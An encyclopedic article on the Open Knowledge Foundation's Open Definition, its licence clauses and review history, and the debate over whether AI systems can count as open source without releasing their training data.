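# The Open Definition and the dispute over what counts as open-source AI

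## What the Open Definition requires

The Open Definition is a short standard for deciding when data and other content count as "open". The Open Knowledge Foundation, a British non-profit, circulated the first draft in 2005 and published the current version, 2.1, in November 2015. Its summary begins "Knowledge is open if anyone is free to access, use, modify, and share it", and the only conditions it permits are ones that keep track of where a work came from or keep the work open. The definition also bears on the newer dispute over whether a developer can call an AI system open source while withholding its training data.

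### Origins

Rufus Pollock founded the Open Knowledge Foundation in Cambridge, England, in May 2004. The launch notice by Pollock (2004) committed it to promoting "the openness of all forms of knowledge". A month later, the foundation published a short essay, *the three meanings of open* (2004), which divided openness into legal, social and technological kinds. Its legal standard was laxer than any the foundation published afterwards, since permission to copy for non-commercial purposes was enough. Its standard for the form of data was demanding and required the raw contents of a database, not just a web page for searching it. The essay compared the raw contents to software's source code, which people write and edit, and the web page to the compiled version, which computers run.

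In *RFC*, the email of 21 August 2005 that carried the definition's first draft, Pollock (2005) observed that openness had spread from software to journals, genetics and maps. He expected licences to multiply and the meaning of "open" to blur. Writing later for Open Knowledge, as the foundation was called for some years, he illustrated the problem with flood risk. A householder who wants to know the risk needs a map that places the house relative to the river, and a record of how often the river floods. If the two datasets carry different "open" licences, the householder may need a lawyer to find out whether combining them is legal, and it may not be. Where thousands of volunteers built a dataset, changing its licence could mean asking every one of them. Pollock's solution was a common test that any licence could pass or fail. The foundation did not set out to write or recommend licences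 of its own, according to Open Knowledge's *About*.

Most of the test already existed. Debian (1997), a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, had adopted guidelines, drafted by Bruce Perens, for deciding which programs were free software. In February 1998 the newly founded Open Source Initiative turned these into the Open Source Definition, its criteria for open-source software licences, by revising them and removing the references to Debian. Pollock's draft borrowed from that text in turn. An annotated copy of version 1.0 from Open Knowledge marks five of the eleven clauses as "taken directly" from the Open Source Definition, and the join is visible: one clause grants rights to everyone who receives "the program", in a standard that excluded software. (The reason for the exclusion was that earlier work already dealt with software adequately.)

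Version 1.0 of the Open Definition relaxed an important criterion of the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006), which requires a program to come with its source code, in the form a programmer would prefer for changing it. The Open Definition required only "a convenient and modifiable form".

### From version 1.0 to version 2.1

Open Knowledge's *History* dates version 1.0 to July 2006, after three drafts, but Pollock (2006) announced it to the foundation's mailing list only in September, in *Release of v1.0 of the open knowledge definition*. Version 1.1 (November 2009) made very minor corrections, and version 2.0 (October 2014) was a complete rewrite. According to Open Knowledge, the main structural change in version 2.0 was to separate the definition of an open licence from the definition of an open work. A work needs an open licence to be open, but the licence alone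 is not enough. Pollock and Walsh had already explained in *Open Knowledge* why both matter, describing "a large gap between being allowed and being able" to combine data.

The rewrite also caused a dispute over file formats. Open Knowledge's *Version 2.0* required data to come in an open format *or*, at the very least, in one that some piece of free software could process. On the day of release, Benjamin Ooghe-Tabanou of the French campaign group Regards Citoyens pointed out that Microsoft Excel files now qualified, because the free office suite LibreOffice can open them. Campaigners like him had spent years telling officials that Excel files were not open. Wolf (2014), in *OD v2 accepts Excel as OpenData*, defended the rule by arguing that a free program is still free when it runs on Windows, so data that LibreOffice can fully use should still count as open whatever its file format. Tangui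 Morlier, also of Regards Citoyens, objected that programmers had reverse-engineered nearly every proprietary format, sometimes at legal risk, so the rule would exclude almost nothing. He proposed changing the "or" to an "and", so that data would have to meet both conditions.

Wolf's argument is hard to fault for a single file that people can already open. Morlier was worried about what publishers would get away with, and version 2.1 adopted his "and". The Advisory Council, the volunteers who maintain the definition, approved the new version by 11 votes to 1, in a notice with the misspelt title *Open Defintion 2.1 Approved*. The announcement by Lainchbury and Pollock, the council's chair and the foundation's president, listed the main changes:

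- The text now expressly covers works in the public domain, which have no licence because no copyright restricts them.
- Machine readability and open format became separate requirements.
- A format must now be free of restrictions and also fully processable with at least one free software tool.
- A closing note credits Debian, Perens and the Open Source Definition.

Open Knowledge's word-by-word comparison of the two versions shows that 2.1 also loosened the format rule in one respect, by no longer requiring a published specification. The drafters also gave "must", "should" and "may" their fixed meanings from internet engineering standards, where "must" marks an absolute requirement, "should" a strong recommendation and "may" a free choice. Version 2.1 is still the official text, despite an attempt at a third version.

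### What a work must satisfy

Section 1 of version 2.1 sets four requirements for a work, meaning any item or piece of knowledge that one person passes to another.

Clause 1.1 requires the work to be in the public domain or under an open licence. Any side agreement, such as a website's terms of use, must not contradict the licence. Under clause 1.2, the publisher must provide the work as a whole, for no more than a reasonable one-time cost of reproduction, and should offer it as a free download. According to the notes to version 1.0, the phrase "as a whole" stops a publisher from releasing a database a few entries at a time.

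Clause 1.3 requires the work to be in a form that a computer can readily process and whose "individual elements" people can easily access and change. The drafters never explained that phrase. According to meeting notes published by Lainchbury (2015), Wolf was uncomfortable with the lack of written guidance on it and suggested deleting "individual", but the word stayed. Clause 1.4 is the format rule that resulted from the Excel dispute.

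### What a licence must allow and may demand

Section 2 defines an open licence. It must grant nine permissions, and grant them irrevocably:

- 2.1.1, use: people may use the work freely.
- 2.1.2, redistribution: they may pass it on or sell it, alone or in a collection.
- 2.1.3, modification: they may adapt it and distribute the result on the original terms.
- 2.1.4, separation: they may do all of this with any part of it.
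- 2.1.5, compilation: they may distribute it next to other works, and its licence must not restrict those other works.
- 2.1.6, non-discrimination: the licence must not exclude any person or group.
- 2.1.7, propagation: everyone who receives a copy gets the same rights, without agreeing to further legal terms.
- 2.1.8, any purpose: the licence must not rule out any field of activity.
- 2.1.9, no charge: the licence must not make payment a condition.

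The permission to sell is consistent with the ban on licence fees. A shop may sell printed copies of an open atlas, but the atlas's licence cannot require the shop to pay the mapmaker a royalty.

A licence may limit these permissions only through the seven conditions in section 2.2. It may require credit to contributors, if this is not onerous (2.2.1), and may require modified versions to carry a new name or version number or otherwise indicate the changes (2.2.2). A share-alike term may require copies and adapted versions to stay under the same or a similar licence (2.2.3). The licence may also require people to keep copyright notices and identify the licence (2.2.4), and may forbid technical locks that would prevent people from exercising their rights (2.2.6). Clause 2.2.7 deals mainly with patents. It allows a licence to require anyone who modifies the work to license the patents that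 others need, and to withdraw permissions from anyone who sues over those patents.

The remaining condition, 2.2.5, matters most for the argument about AI. A licence *may* require anyone who distributes the work to provide it in the form people would prefer to work from when modifying it. The Open Source Definition makes this compulsory for software, but under the Open Definition a work can be fully open without it. The drafters considered going further. Lainchbury's notes contain a sentence for clause 1.4 saying that a work "should" come in the form preferred for modifying it, and they mention a discussion of whether to require raw source for everything, with video as the awkward example. The sentence is not in the final text, and the word "should" would have made it only a recommendation.

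### A bus timetable

Suppose a city publishes its bus timetable in three ways. The first is a plain-text spreadsheet, with commas between the columns, under CC BY, the Creative Commons licence that lets people do anything with a work if they credit its source. The second is a PDF scan of the printed timetable, also under CC BY. The third is the same spreadsheet under a licence that allows only non-commercial use. Anyone can download each complete file for free.

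| Clause | Spreadsheet, CC BY | Scanned PDF, CC BY | Spreadsheet, non-commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Open licence or public domain | Passes | Passes | Fails, because the licence breaches 2.1.2 and 2.1.8 |
| 1.2 Access to the whole | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 1.3 Machine readability | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 1.4 Open format | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Open work? | Yes | No | No |

CC BY conforms to the Open Definition, as Communia's *Open Definition 2.0 released* confirms, so both of the files that carry it pass clause 1.1. The scan fails clause 1.3 because it is only an image of a page, and a programmer who wants the 8.15 from the station has to extract it with character recognition or type it in by hand. The PDF format itself is not the problem, since anyone may use it and free programs can process it. A PDF with selectable text would be less clear-cut, although in a 2013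 post, which appears in the P2P Foundation's *Open Definition*, the foundation grouped tables in PDFs with paper printouts as extremely difficult to work with.

The non-commercial spreadsheet meets the definition's technical requirements, but its licence is not open. A company could not use the timetable in an app that it sells, and none of the seven conditions in section 2.2 permits such a limit. This failure is worse than the scan's because only the city, or whoever else holds the rights, can change the licence, whereas anyone may legally transcribe the scan and publish the result as an open spreadsheet.

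If the city had used an Excel workbook under CC BY, the data would qualify as open only if Microsoft's format places no restrictions on its use. Version 2.1 has no list of approved formats to check.

### The parts of an AI system

An AI system has several parts, whereas a timetable is a single file. Training data is the material from which a model learns, such as a large collection of text. Training code is the program that trains the model on that data. For a language model, it feeds in a passage, compares the model's prediction of the next word or fragment with the real one, and slightly adjusts a very large set of numbers to improve later predictions. After many repetitions, the developer fixes those numbers, which are the model's weights. Inference code loads the weights and uses them to answer questions. PBS reports that Meta made the inference code and weights available when it released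 its language model LLaMA in February 2023.

The Open Source Initiative notes that publishing only a model's weights leaves out the training code and the training dataset. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot reconstruct a model from the weights, the training code or the data alone. These parts also fall under different but overlapping legal regimes, which the Linux Foundation's *The Open Source Legacy and AI’s Licensing Challenge* says include copyright, database rights and trade secrets.

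Training data falls under the Open Definition and code under the Open Source Definition. Weights are harder to classify because nobody wrote them as source code, and *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) finds no agreement on whether ordinary open-source licences can govern them. The Linux Foundation and several large companies have written a single licence, OpenMDW, for all the parts of an AI system. According to Open Source For You, they submitted it to the Open Source Initiative in August 2026. A shared licence makes the permissions uniform, but a developer could apply it to the weights and still keep the data private.

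The Open Definition does not fill that gap, because it has no rule for what a work includes. Suppose a developer publishes only the weights, under CC BY and in an open format. If the work is the weights, the release plausibly meets all four requirements, since the file is complete, a computer can read it easily, and anyone can look up and change any number in it. But if the work is the whole system, the release fails clause 1.2 because the data and training code are missing. Version 1.0 called a collection of works a "package" and allowed that a package might itself count as a work, but version 2.1 dropped the term. The clauses on separation and compilation in version 2.1 cover what people may do with the parts they receive, but do not specify which parts a publisher has to supply.

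Nobody would call the city's timetable spreadsheet closed just because the city kept back the passenger surveys and scheduling software behind it. By that reasoning, model weights could be open without their training data. But the comparison is imperfect. A user can fix a wrong departure time by editing its cell in the spreadsheet, but can't fix a model's false answer this way because no single weight stores it.

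## How it shaped licences, and whether open must mean any use

The Open Knowledge Foundation created the Advisory Council in autumn 2007 to maintain the definition and decide which licences conform to it, according to the foundation's *Advisory Council*. The first members named in the foundation's launch notice included the open-access advocate Peter Suber, the Cambridge chemist Peter Murray-Rust and Luis Villa, who had ties to the Open Source Initiative. A new member needed at least one supporter on the council and no objectors.

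### The council and its lists

Linksvayer (2012), who chaired the council at the time, described its work as curating the definition, helping licence drafters and keeping lists of licences that pass and fail. The council reviewed each licence on a public mailing list for at least two weeks, and preferred to see it before it was final. In his review of 2013, Linksvayer complained that finished licences often had ambiguities their drafters had not noticed, which made approval difficult.

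The Open Knowledge Foundation's *Conformant Licenses* recommends six licences. To be recommended, a licence must be usable by any organisation in any country, compatible with other major open licences and widely used today.

| Conditions | Creative Commons (content and data) | Open Data Commons (data only) |
|---|---|---|
| None | CC0 | PDDL |
| Attribution | CC BY 4.0 | ODC-By |
| Attribution and share-alike | CC BY-SA 4.0 | ODbL |

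The Open Data Commons licences are the foundation's own, although it originally intended not to write any, so their place on the list is not evidence of outside influence. Lawyers wrote them for databases, where the rights in the collection can differ from the rights in each entry. The best known is the Open Database License, or ODbL. A publisher that adds footpaths to an ODbL map database and sells printed maps made from it must tell buyers about the database and its licence, and must offer the improved database under the ODbL. The publisher can choose other terms for the printed maps, because the share-alike duty applies only to the database. OpenStreetMap, the volunteer-made map of the world, wanted firmer legal ground and a licence designed for data, so it moved from a Creative Commons licence to the ODbL, completing the change in September 2012.

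The council approved the 4.0 versions of CC BY and CC BY-SA at the end of 2013. Earlier versions had already passed, but the council put the new ones through the full process, and Linksvayer reports that Creative Commons fixed one potential problem that came up on the mailing list.

The licences below the shortlist conform to the definition, but each either suits only one organisation or has few users. Several are government licences, and the council approved version 2.0 of the British, Canadian and German ones but not version 1.0.

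The Open Knowledge Foundation's *Non-Conformant Licenses* explains, clause by clause, why some licences fail the Open Definition. Creative Commons' non-commercial licences fail because they exclude business, and its no-derivatives licences fail because they forbid adapted versions. The ban on adapted versions is severe for data, since someone who corrects a departure time in a bus timetable, or merges the timetable with a neighbouring city's, could not publish the result. Creative Commons' former Developing Nations licence, despite its generous purpose, failed the rule against discriminating between groups because it gave people in poorer countries freedoms that it withheld from everyone else.

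### Canada's licence

The council's review of Canada's Open Government Licence shows how much a volunteer committee could change. Canada had promised a new licence in April 2012. Its departments used inconsistent licences with restrictive clauses. According to the government's account in the Open Government Partnership's *Case Study (2013): Canada’s Open Government Licence* (2013), only a lawyer could understand their language. An existing Creative Commons licence would have solved these problems. In *OGL-Canada proposal feedback from the Open Definition Advisory Council*, council member Mewhort (2013) recalled that he and others had proposed one, and gathered that the government wanted to keep control of its licence.

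The government published a draft in November 2012, and Linksvayer submitted the council's comments on 31 January 2013. The council mainly objected to making it a condition that users must not suggest they had official status or the government's endorsement. Users must obey a licence's conditions to keep their permission, and the definition allows only a short list of conditions, which does not include this one. The council, which did not want people to pose as officials either, therefore suggested making the rule an exemption, meaning something the licence never permitted. Other laws could then deal with impostors.

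The comments raised three smaller points:

- The draft gave no right to use information "subject to other intellectual property rights". Read literally, a trademark somewhere in a dataset might remove permission to use the dataset at all.
- It gave no right to use the government's domain names, and the council could not tell what this meant. A limit on linking to government web pages would harm the internet.
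- It excluded all personal data, which might cover the names of senior officials or company directors that were already on public record.

Mark Levene of Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat answered within a week. In Levene (2013), *OGL-Canada proposal feedback from the Open Definition Advisory Council*, he agreed to replace "personal data" with the definition in Canada's Privacy Act, which permits the release of details like those in the council's examples, but he was not convinced about the other changes. Linksvayer replied that two of the comments had probably become confused. He conceded that he was not sure the endorsement condition would make the licence fail, though he suspected other members felt more strongly.

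In June, Levene sent the council the finished licence and reported that the government had moved the endorsement rule to its own section "in response specifically to the OD comments" (Levene, 2013, *Open Government Licence*). Attribution was now the only thing users had to do. The final text, reproduced in SPDX's *Open Government Licence*, no longer mentions domain names but keeps the clause on other intellectual property rights almost unchanged.

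The council approved the licence on 11 July 2013 with five votes in favour (Linksvayer, 2013, *OGL Canada 2.0 conformance decision time*). Villa voted for it but wanted to change the definition so that the council could reject "misguided" licences made for a single government. His concern was justified, because Canadian provinces and cities wrote their own variants, each of which needed a separate review. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *Canadian Sub-national Open Government Licenses* lists only one as approved, from the city of Surrey. The council had improved Canada's wording but had not prevented the spread of incompatible licences, the problem Pollock had set out to solve.

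### How far the influence went

Levene's email is the best evidence that the Open Definition changed a licence written outside the foundation. He had a motive to be polite because he wanted the council's approval, but the licence does contain the change he described. Most other claims of influence come from people involved in the project. Linksvayer credited two years of feedback from the Open Definition community for its approval of version 2.0 of Britain's licence. In 2023 the Open Knowledge Foundation said the definition had guided legislation and influenced state and municipal policies, without naming any. It also said volunteers had translated the definition into 41 languages.

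The European Union's Open Data Directive of 2019 describes open data as data in an open format that anyone can freely use, re-use and share for any purpose. This wording is very close to the Open Definition's summary, but the similarity alone does not show that the drafters took it from there.

### The case for any purpose

Canada's licence permits use "for any lawful purpose". The council accepted this limit, which forbids only what the law already forbids. But clause 2.1.8 of the definition does not allow a licence to ban a lawful use.

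One reason is compatibility. If the map in Pollock's flood-risk example came with a ban on use by insurers, and the flood records with a ban on commercial use, anyone who published the two together would have to obey both. A project that draws on fifty datasets might have to obey fifty bans. Linksvayer similarly complained that government licences take users time to understand and split open material into parts that people cannot legally combine.

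A second reason is that a restriction gives the rights holder the power to block uses it dislikes. Britain's first Open Government Licence required users not to mislead others. A city that published its spending under such a term could threaten a newspaper whose analysis it disliked, and the newspaper would have to consider whether it might lose its right to use the data. The council praised Canada for leaving out this term, which it called redundant and harmful to interoperability.

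The council also thought that harms were a matter for the law. In its comments to Canada, it explained that if someone used published names for a junk mailing list, data protection law might apply, and the licence did not need to cover it. A legislature can weigh competing interests and a court can hear both sides, whereas the author of a licence answers to nobody. But this argument depends on the law covering the harm, which it usually did for government spreadsheets in 2013 but may not yet do for a new technology.

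In a comment on version 1.1, the Open Knowledge Foundation also justified the ban on discrimination on the grounds that open knowledge benefits most when the widest variety of people can contribute to it.

### The case for restrictions

Some AI developers want to prevent particular uses of their models. Responsible AI Licences let people use, change and share a model but forbid a list of uses that the developer considers harmful. Other developers put the list in a separate acceptable-use policy that the licence makes binding. Supporters of both approaches argue that a developer who releases weights cannot recall them, and that a contract may be the only protection where legislators have not acted.

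The argument fairly explains why a developer would want to restrict use, but it is weaker as a case that the restriction works. A licence works only against people who care about breaching it, and a developer can rarely see what someone does with a model on a private computer. The restriction is likely to deter a hospital with a legal department more than a criminal. It has more force against a large company that operates in public.

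Another complaint is about extraction, where companies take what communities have made and give nothing back. Gimpel (2026), in *Navigating the Paradox of Open*, describes AI crawlers that copy open projects on a large scale and leave the projects' volunteers with growing infrastructure bills. Creative Commons' *CC Licenses Data Governance and the African Context* (2026) discusses new licences for African data, including NOODL and Esethu, and asks how "open" must change to remain just. A statement on the Creative Commons website says that true openness is "not free-for-all extraction".

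Server overload is a separate problem from licensing, because crawlers would send too many requests whatever the licence permitted. A project can slow crawlers down and offer the complete dataset as a single download without making its data any less open.

The harder case is a community that records thousands of hours of speech in its own language, which a foreign company then uses to train a commercial product. Under an open licence, the company owes the community no more than credit, unless the licence has a share-alike term and the company distributes something that counts as an adapted version of the recordings. The community might prefer a licence that lets local researchers use the recordings for free but makes large foreign companies pay. That licence would not meet the Open Definition, for the same reason that the Developing Nations licence didn't, and also because the definition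 forbids making payment a condition. Here the definition does protect the stronger party, and its defenders have to argue that everyone else's freedom to use the data justifies this.

In *The AI Action Summit Civil Society's Possible Impact* (2025), Creative Commons called a shift from CC BY to its more restrictive non-commercial, no-derivatives licence "misguided".

### Testing a restricted model licence

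Suppose a developer releases a model's weights free of charge, in an open format, under a licence with four special terms:

1. Nobody may use the model for medical diagnosis.
2. Companies with more than 100 million users need separate permission.
3. Nobody may use the model to break the law.
4. Everyone who receives a copy must accept the developer's usage policy, which the developer may revise at any time.

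The first term breaches clause 2.1.8 because diagnosis is a field of activity. The Open Source Definition has a parallel rule that gives genetic research as an example of a use no licence may prohibit, as a comparison by the Open Knowledge Foundation shows. The first term does not breach the non-discrimination clause, 2.1.6, because it applies equally to a hospital and a hobbyist. The second term breaches that clause because it singles out a group of companies.

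The third term would probably pass, because the council approved Canada's "any lawful purpose" wording. The fourth fails clause 2.1.7, because it requires recipients to agree to further terms. The permissions are also not irrevocable, because the developer can tighten the policy later.

Removing the last three terms would not make the licence open, because a licence that forbids even one field of use does not meet the Open Definition. The developer might still have good reasons for the ban, and could call the model "available with restrictions" without misleading anyone.

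### An unfinished revision

The council's activity faded soon after it finished version 2.1. The newest entry in the Open Knowledge Foundation's *Updates*, from April 2016, contains notes of a call held the previous December. The council had also never solved its lack of members from outside Europe and North America, which Linksvayer called an "embarrassing failure" in 2013.

In March 2023 the foundation announced that it would rethink the definition and renew the council. Its reasons included AI products that called themselves open, and newer concerns such as "data extractivism" and digital colonialism. It began with a workshop at MozFest, the Mozilla Foundation's festival, where participants talked in separate groups by language. The Open Knowledge Foundation published six takeaways:

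- **Diversity:** the original drafters had been well-known experts from similar backgrounds.
- **Governance:** the definition needed a new way of making decisions that actively included other people.
- **Misuse:** many things called "open" met none of the criteria, and participants wanted a way to report them.
- **Ethics:** some participants questioned "for any purpose" and pointed to Responsible AI Licences or a rule to "do no evil".
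- **Universality:** some wanted one definition for everyone, others a definition that varied with context.
- **Language:** the text should drop its legal and technical jargon.

Several of these conflict. A definition that varies with context would be hard to police for misuse, and "do no evil" is plain language but gives lawyers little to apply. The foundation promised to propose a governance model in the coming months. It held further sessions at RightsCon in Costa Rica in June and at Wikimania in Singapore on 15 August, where Petti, Matos and colleagues presented the project (*Updating the Open Definition to meet the challenges of today*, 2023). The Open Knowledge Foundation (2023) said the Wikimania session aimed to "problematise each sentence" of version 2.1 and reach a consensus.

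No new text followed. In 2024 Alek Tarkowski, a board member of Creative Commons, called the definition "unfortunately, currently dormant" in an Open Source Initiative forum discussion, *Welcome diverse approaches to training data*. He considered it crucial because it did for content what the Open Source Definition did for code. But he thought a standard for licences was no longer enough, and that AI needed another for how people govern data and make it available.

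The foundation tried again on 18 November 2025, at a symposium in Rio de Janeiro. It proposed to relaunch the council and start a worldwide process to write version 3 (OFA Symposium, *A process for Open Definition v3*, 2025). AI would be a major focus, but the new definition would also cover other "sociotechnical systems". It should also resist openwashing, which means calling something open when it meets no recognised standard. The proposal did not settle whether "for any purpose" would stay.

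By early December 2026 the Open Knowledge Foundation had published no draft of version 3. "Updating the Open Definition" is still on its list of projects, but its recent work has had different aims. In November 2026 it launched a website for *The Sharing Shift*, a joint project with a French research centre. The project seeks "enforceable boundaries" on how others use shared data. The foundation had already supported a paper by Melanie Dulong de Rosnay and Yaniv Benhamou that proposes licence restrictions to protect shared resources and the political values of the communities behind them. Depending on the details, licences with such restrictions could fail to meet the foundation's own definition, which may be one reason version 3 is difficult to write.

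For open-source AI, the Open Knowledge Foundation has turned to another organisation's finished standard, the Open Source AI Definition. It planned a session on how to apply the definition with the Open Source Initiative and Creative Commons, for a meeting in Paris in November 2026. The foundation's *Attribution, Commons and Open Source AI* (2026) lists the questions for discussion, including licensing, verification and whether it helps to distinguish open weights from open-source AI.

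## The case for accepting a description of the training data

On 28 October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its standard for AI systems, the Open Source AI Definition, or OSAID. The most contentious part of the project was allowing developers to meet the definition while keeping their training data private, as long as they describe the data thoroughly and publish the code and weights.

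### What the OSAID requires

An open-source AI system must give everyone four freedoms: to use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without changes. In a footnote, the Open Source Initiative credits these to the Free Software Definition, an older standard for programs. The text never mentions the Open Definition, but the two are similar because both descend from the free-software movement's rules. Some people have also been involved with both. Luis Villa, an early member of the Open Definition's Advisory Council, spoke in the Open Source Initiative's public discussions on AI in 2022 and 2023.

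The OSAID makes access to the preferred form for making modifications a precondition of the four freedoms, whereas the Open Definition merely allows a licence to demand it. For a machine-learning system, that form has three elements:

- **Data information:** a description detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". It must explain where all the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled, processed and filtered it. It must also list the data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, including for a fee, and give the place to get it. The description must be under terms approved by the Open Source Initiative.
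- **Code:** the complete source code for preparing the data, training the system and running it, under an approved licence.
- **Parameters:** the weights and other settings, under approved terms.

The word "terms" is deliberately broader than "licence". The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that nobody yet knows whether copyright covers weights, so some other legal instrument may be needed to guarantee the freedoms. Share-alike conditions are acceptable for all three elements.

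The Open Definition leaves it unclear whether a developer who publishes only the weights has published a whole work. The OSAID settles this by requiring anything called "open source weights" to come with the data information and code used to produce them.

### How the data became optional

The Open Source Initiative began work on its definition of open-source AI in 2022 and at first expected to finish in 2025. Its partners feared that European regulators would write their own definition before then, so the board set a deadline of October 2024. The board also required the definition to include examples of real systems that met it, which ruled out a standard that no system yet met.

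In February 2024, volunteers formed four working groups, with 32 listed members in all. Each group studied one system: Meta's Llama 2, the language models BLOOM and Pythia, or the computer-vision software OpenCV. The members voted on which components people needed in order to use, study, modify and share it. The organisers sorted the combined results into four bands:

| Band | Components |
|---|---|
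| Required | Code for training, validating, testing and running the model; its architecture and parameters; supporting libraries and tools |
| Likely required | Code for preparing the data |
| Maybe required | Datasets for training and testing; instructions for use; a research paper |
| Likely not required | Datasets for validation and benchmarking; code for evaluation; a model card, which is a short summary of the model; any other documentation of the data |

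The next draft required only the top two bands. The Open Source Initiative says it drew this line "arbitrarily", to test whether a definition that did not require training data would let in systems that were clearly not open source, such as Llama.

The vote only weakly supports the final rule. It suggests that the volunteers considered code more important than data, but "maybe required" does not mean unnecessary. They also ranked most documentation of the data below the data itself, whereas the OSAID requires a description and makes the data optional. The procedure was also flawed because only the Llama 2 group could cast negative votes. When participants noticed this in September, the organisers removed those votes and got the same result.

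### Testing the draft on real systems

Volunteers then tried the drafts on 13 systems that their developers called open, doing most of the work in May 2024. Most reviewers could not reach a conclusion because they could not find the necessary documentation online. The published results were:

| Result | Systems |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia (EleutherAI), OLMo (Allen Institute for AI), Amber and CrystalCoder (LLM360), T5 (Google) |
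| Would pass under a different licence | BLOOM (BigScience), StarCoder2 (BigCode), Falcon (TII) |
| Failed for lack of required components | Llama 2 (Meta), Grok (xAI), Phi-2 (Microsoft), Mixtral (Mistral) |

These results are rough. LLM360 certified its own models, and three of Pythia's four reviewers worked for its developer, EleutherAI. StarCoder2 has a result but is not on the list of 13. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, written during the review, says Falcon would fail under any licence because it lacked data information, but the final report says a new licence would be enough for it to pass.

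The exercise showed that a definition that doesn't require developers to release their data could still exclude Llama 2 and Grok. It did not test whether a description is as useful as the data, because the reviewers looked for documents and did not try to build equivalent systems from them. The Open Source Initiative later called the results a learning exercise. It decided to keep approving legal terms but not to certify individual AI systems, which leaves others to judge whether a developer's description is good enough.

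### The Paris workshop

On 10 and 11 October 2024, the Open Source Initiative brought 18 experts from 15 countries to Paris to discuss how to design, license and regulate training datasets. They included Renata Ávila, the Open Knowledge Foundation's chief executive. Alek Tarkowski, the Creative Commons board member who had called the Open Definition dormant, had drafted a white paper for the group to discuss. On the first day participants collected possible solutions and voted on priorities, and on the second they wrote proposals in small groups.

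The organisers' account does not record what Ávila proposed. The workshop ended 17 days before the OSAID came out, too late to change it much, and the organisers treated the white paper as a complement to the definition. The workshop instead influenced later thinking about what should happen to data. The Open Source Initiative's report on the meeting, *Open Data and Open Source AI*, called for "critically, open datasets" if AI was to be truly open, which was more than the OSAID required.

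The Open Knowledge Foundation did not endorse the OSAID at its launch. It has since worked closely with the Open Source Initiative, and in 2025 the two launched a research partnership, Open Technology Research, with the campaign group OpenForum Europe, according to the Open Source Initiative's *2025 Annual Report*.

### The copyright argument

Felix Reda, a former member of the European Parliament who sits on the board of Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, endorsed the OSAID as an individual and made the most detailed legal case for it. Reda's *Copyright law makes a case for requiring data information* begins with a difference between software and AI. People who publish open-source software normally own the code or have permission to pass it on, but AI developers often train on material they may copy but not republish.

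Developers may be allowed to copy works for training but not to publish them. The European Union, Japan and Singapore, among others, have text and data mining exceptions that let people copy works for automated analysis without the owner's permission. In the EU, owners can opt out with a machine-readable notice, except where the copying is for scientific research. The EU exceptions cover only copying, so a developer who posts the collected works online still infringes copyright.

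Reda gives the example of a model trained on public web text. The owners have reserved all their rights but have not opted out of data mining, and the text is under version control, so old versions can be identified. The developer can legally train on the text but cannot legally republish it. It can instead publish a record of which versions it used, when and how it retrieved them, and how it divided the text into the small units that a model processes. If the record is good enough, a skilled person can collect the same text and build an equivalent model without either of them breaking the law.

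A definition that required the dataset would disqualify this model. Proprietary developers could keep using the exceptions, while open-source developers would have to give them up or publish their datasets illegally. Reda thought this would be perverse, since legislators had introduced the exceptions partly to help AI research.

Restricting open-source AI to public-domain works would not fully solve the problem, because the public domain varies by country. Works by American government employees are free of copyright in the United States but not necessarily elsewhere. The first version of Mickey Mouse is now in the American public domain, but Reda says Germany still protects it because of an 1892 treaty. There is no complete register of public-domain works. A developer who copies a work has to follow the law where the copying happens, but one who posts it online has to consider the law in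 every country where people can download it.

If open-source status required the training dataset to be available, a model could lose that status after release. EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile, a public dataset that went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement. According to the Open Source Initiative, sharing the Pile appears to be legal in Japan, but whether it is legal in the EU is unclear. Under such a requirement, Pythia might have stopped being open source when the Pile went offline, or remained so only in Japan. That would be a serious problem for anyone who had built a product on the model. The requirement would also penalise developers for disclosing their data, since rivals that train on similar material in secret are harder to sue.

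Reda's argument about what developers can legally publish is convincing, but it does not follow that a model is open whenever its developer has published as much as the law allows. Critics who regard the data as the source code reject that step. His example also favours his case, because ordinary web pages change and disappear. If a page's owner opted out after the first developer had collected it, a second commercial developer in the EU could not legally copy it. The description would still be accurate, but it would no longer be enough to rebuild the same dataset.

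### Private data and everyday modification

Patients may agree to let a hospital train a model on their scans but not to let it publish the scans. If open-source AI required releasing the training data, no such model could qualify, even if the hospital released everything else. With a detailed description of the data, another hospital could assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients and train a similar model. The Open Source Initiative makes a related point about Indigenous knowledge, which communities often protect through rules that are incompatible with open licences.

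Sometimes there is no combined dataset to release. In federated learning, several hospitals can train one model together while each keeps its records on its own computers. They can still publish the code and instructions.

A description works better here than for web text because the second hospital has suitable data of its own. But its patients may be older or its scanners newer, so its model will differ from the first. "Substantially equivalent" therefore cannot mean identical, and the OSAID does not define how close the two models must be.

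The last argument is about how people modify models. Suppose an accountant wants a language model that is better at Portuguese tax law. She would normally take an existing model's weights and train them further on a few thousand tax documents, a process called fine-tuning, rather than train a model from scratch. She needs the weights, suitable code and her own documents, but not the text the original developer used. The Open Source Initiative therefore argues that training data is important for studying a model but not necessarily part of what practitioners use to modify one.

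This is true of fine-tuning, a common kind of modification but not the only one. If the accountant wanted to remove outdated tax guides from the original training data and retrain the model, she would need that data or a close substitute. The Open Source Initiative itself gives a similar example, in which someone removes the non-open material from a training dataset and trains a new model on the rest.

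### Four classes of data

The OSAID's supporters do not treat all data alike. The Open Source Initiative's answers to frequently asked questions divide it into four classes by legal status, and all four are acceptable in an open-source system:

| Class | Meaning | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone may copy, keep, change and reshare it | The data itself |
| Public | Anyone may inspect it while it remains available | Full details of where to get it |
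| Obtainable | Others can acquire it, possibly for a fee | Full details of where to get it |
| Unshareable | The developer cannot share it for reasons it can explain, such as privacy | A detailed description |

The first row is stricter than the OSAID. The answers say that open training data "must be shared", and elsewhere they include "all legally shareable data" in the preferred form for making modifications. The OSAID requires a list of publicly available data and where to obtain it, but its three elements do not include the data itself.

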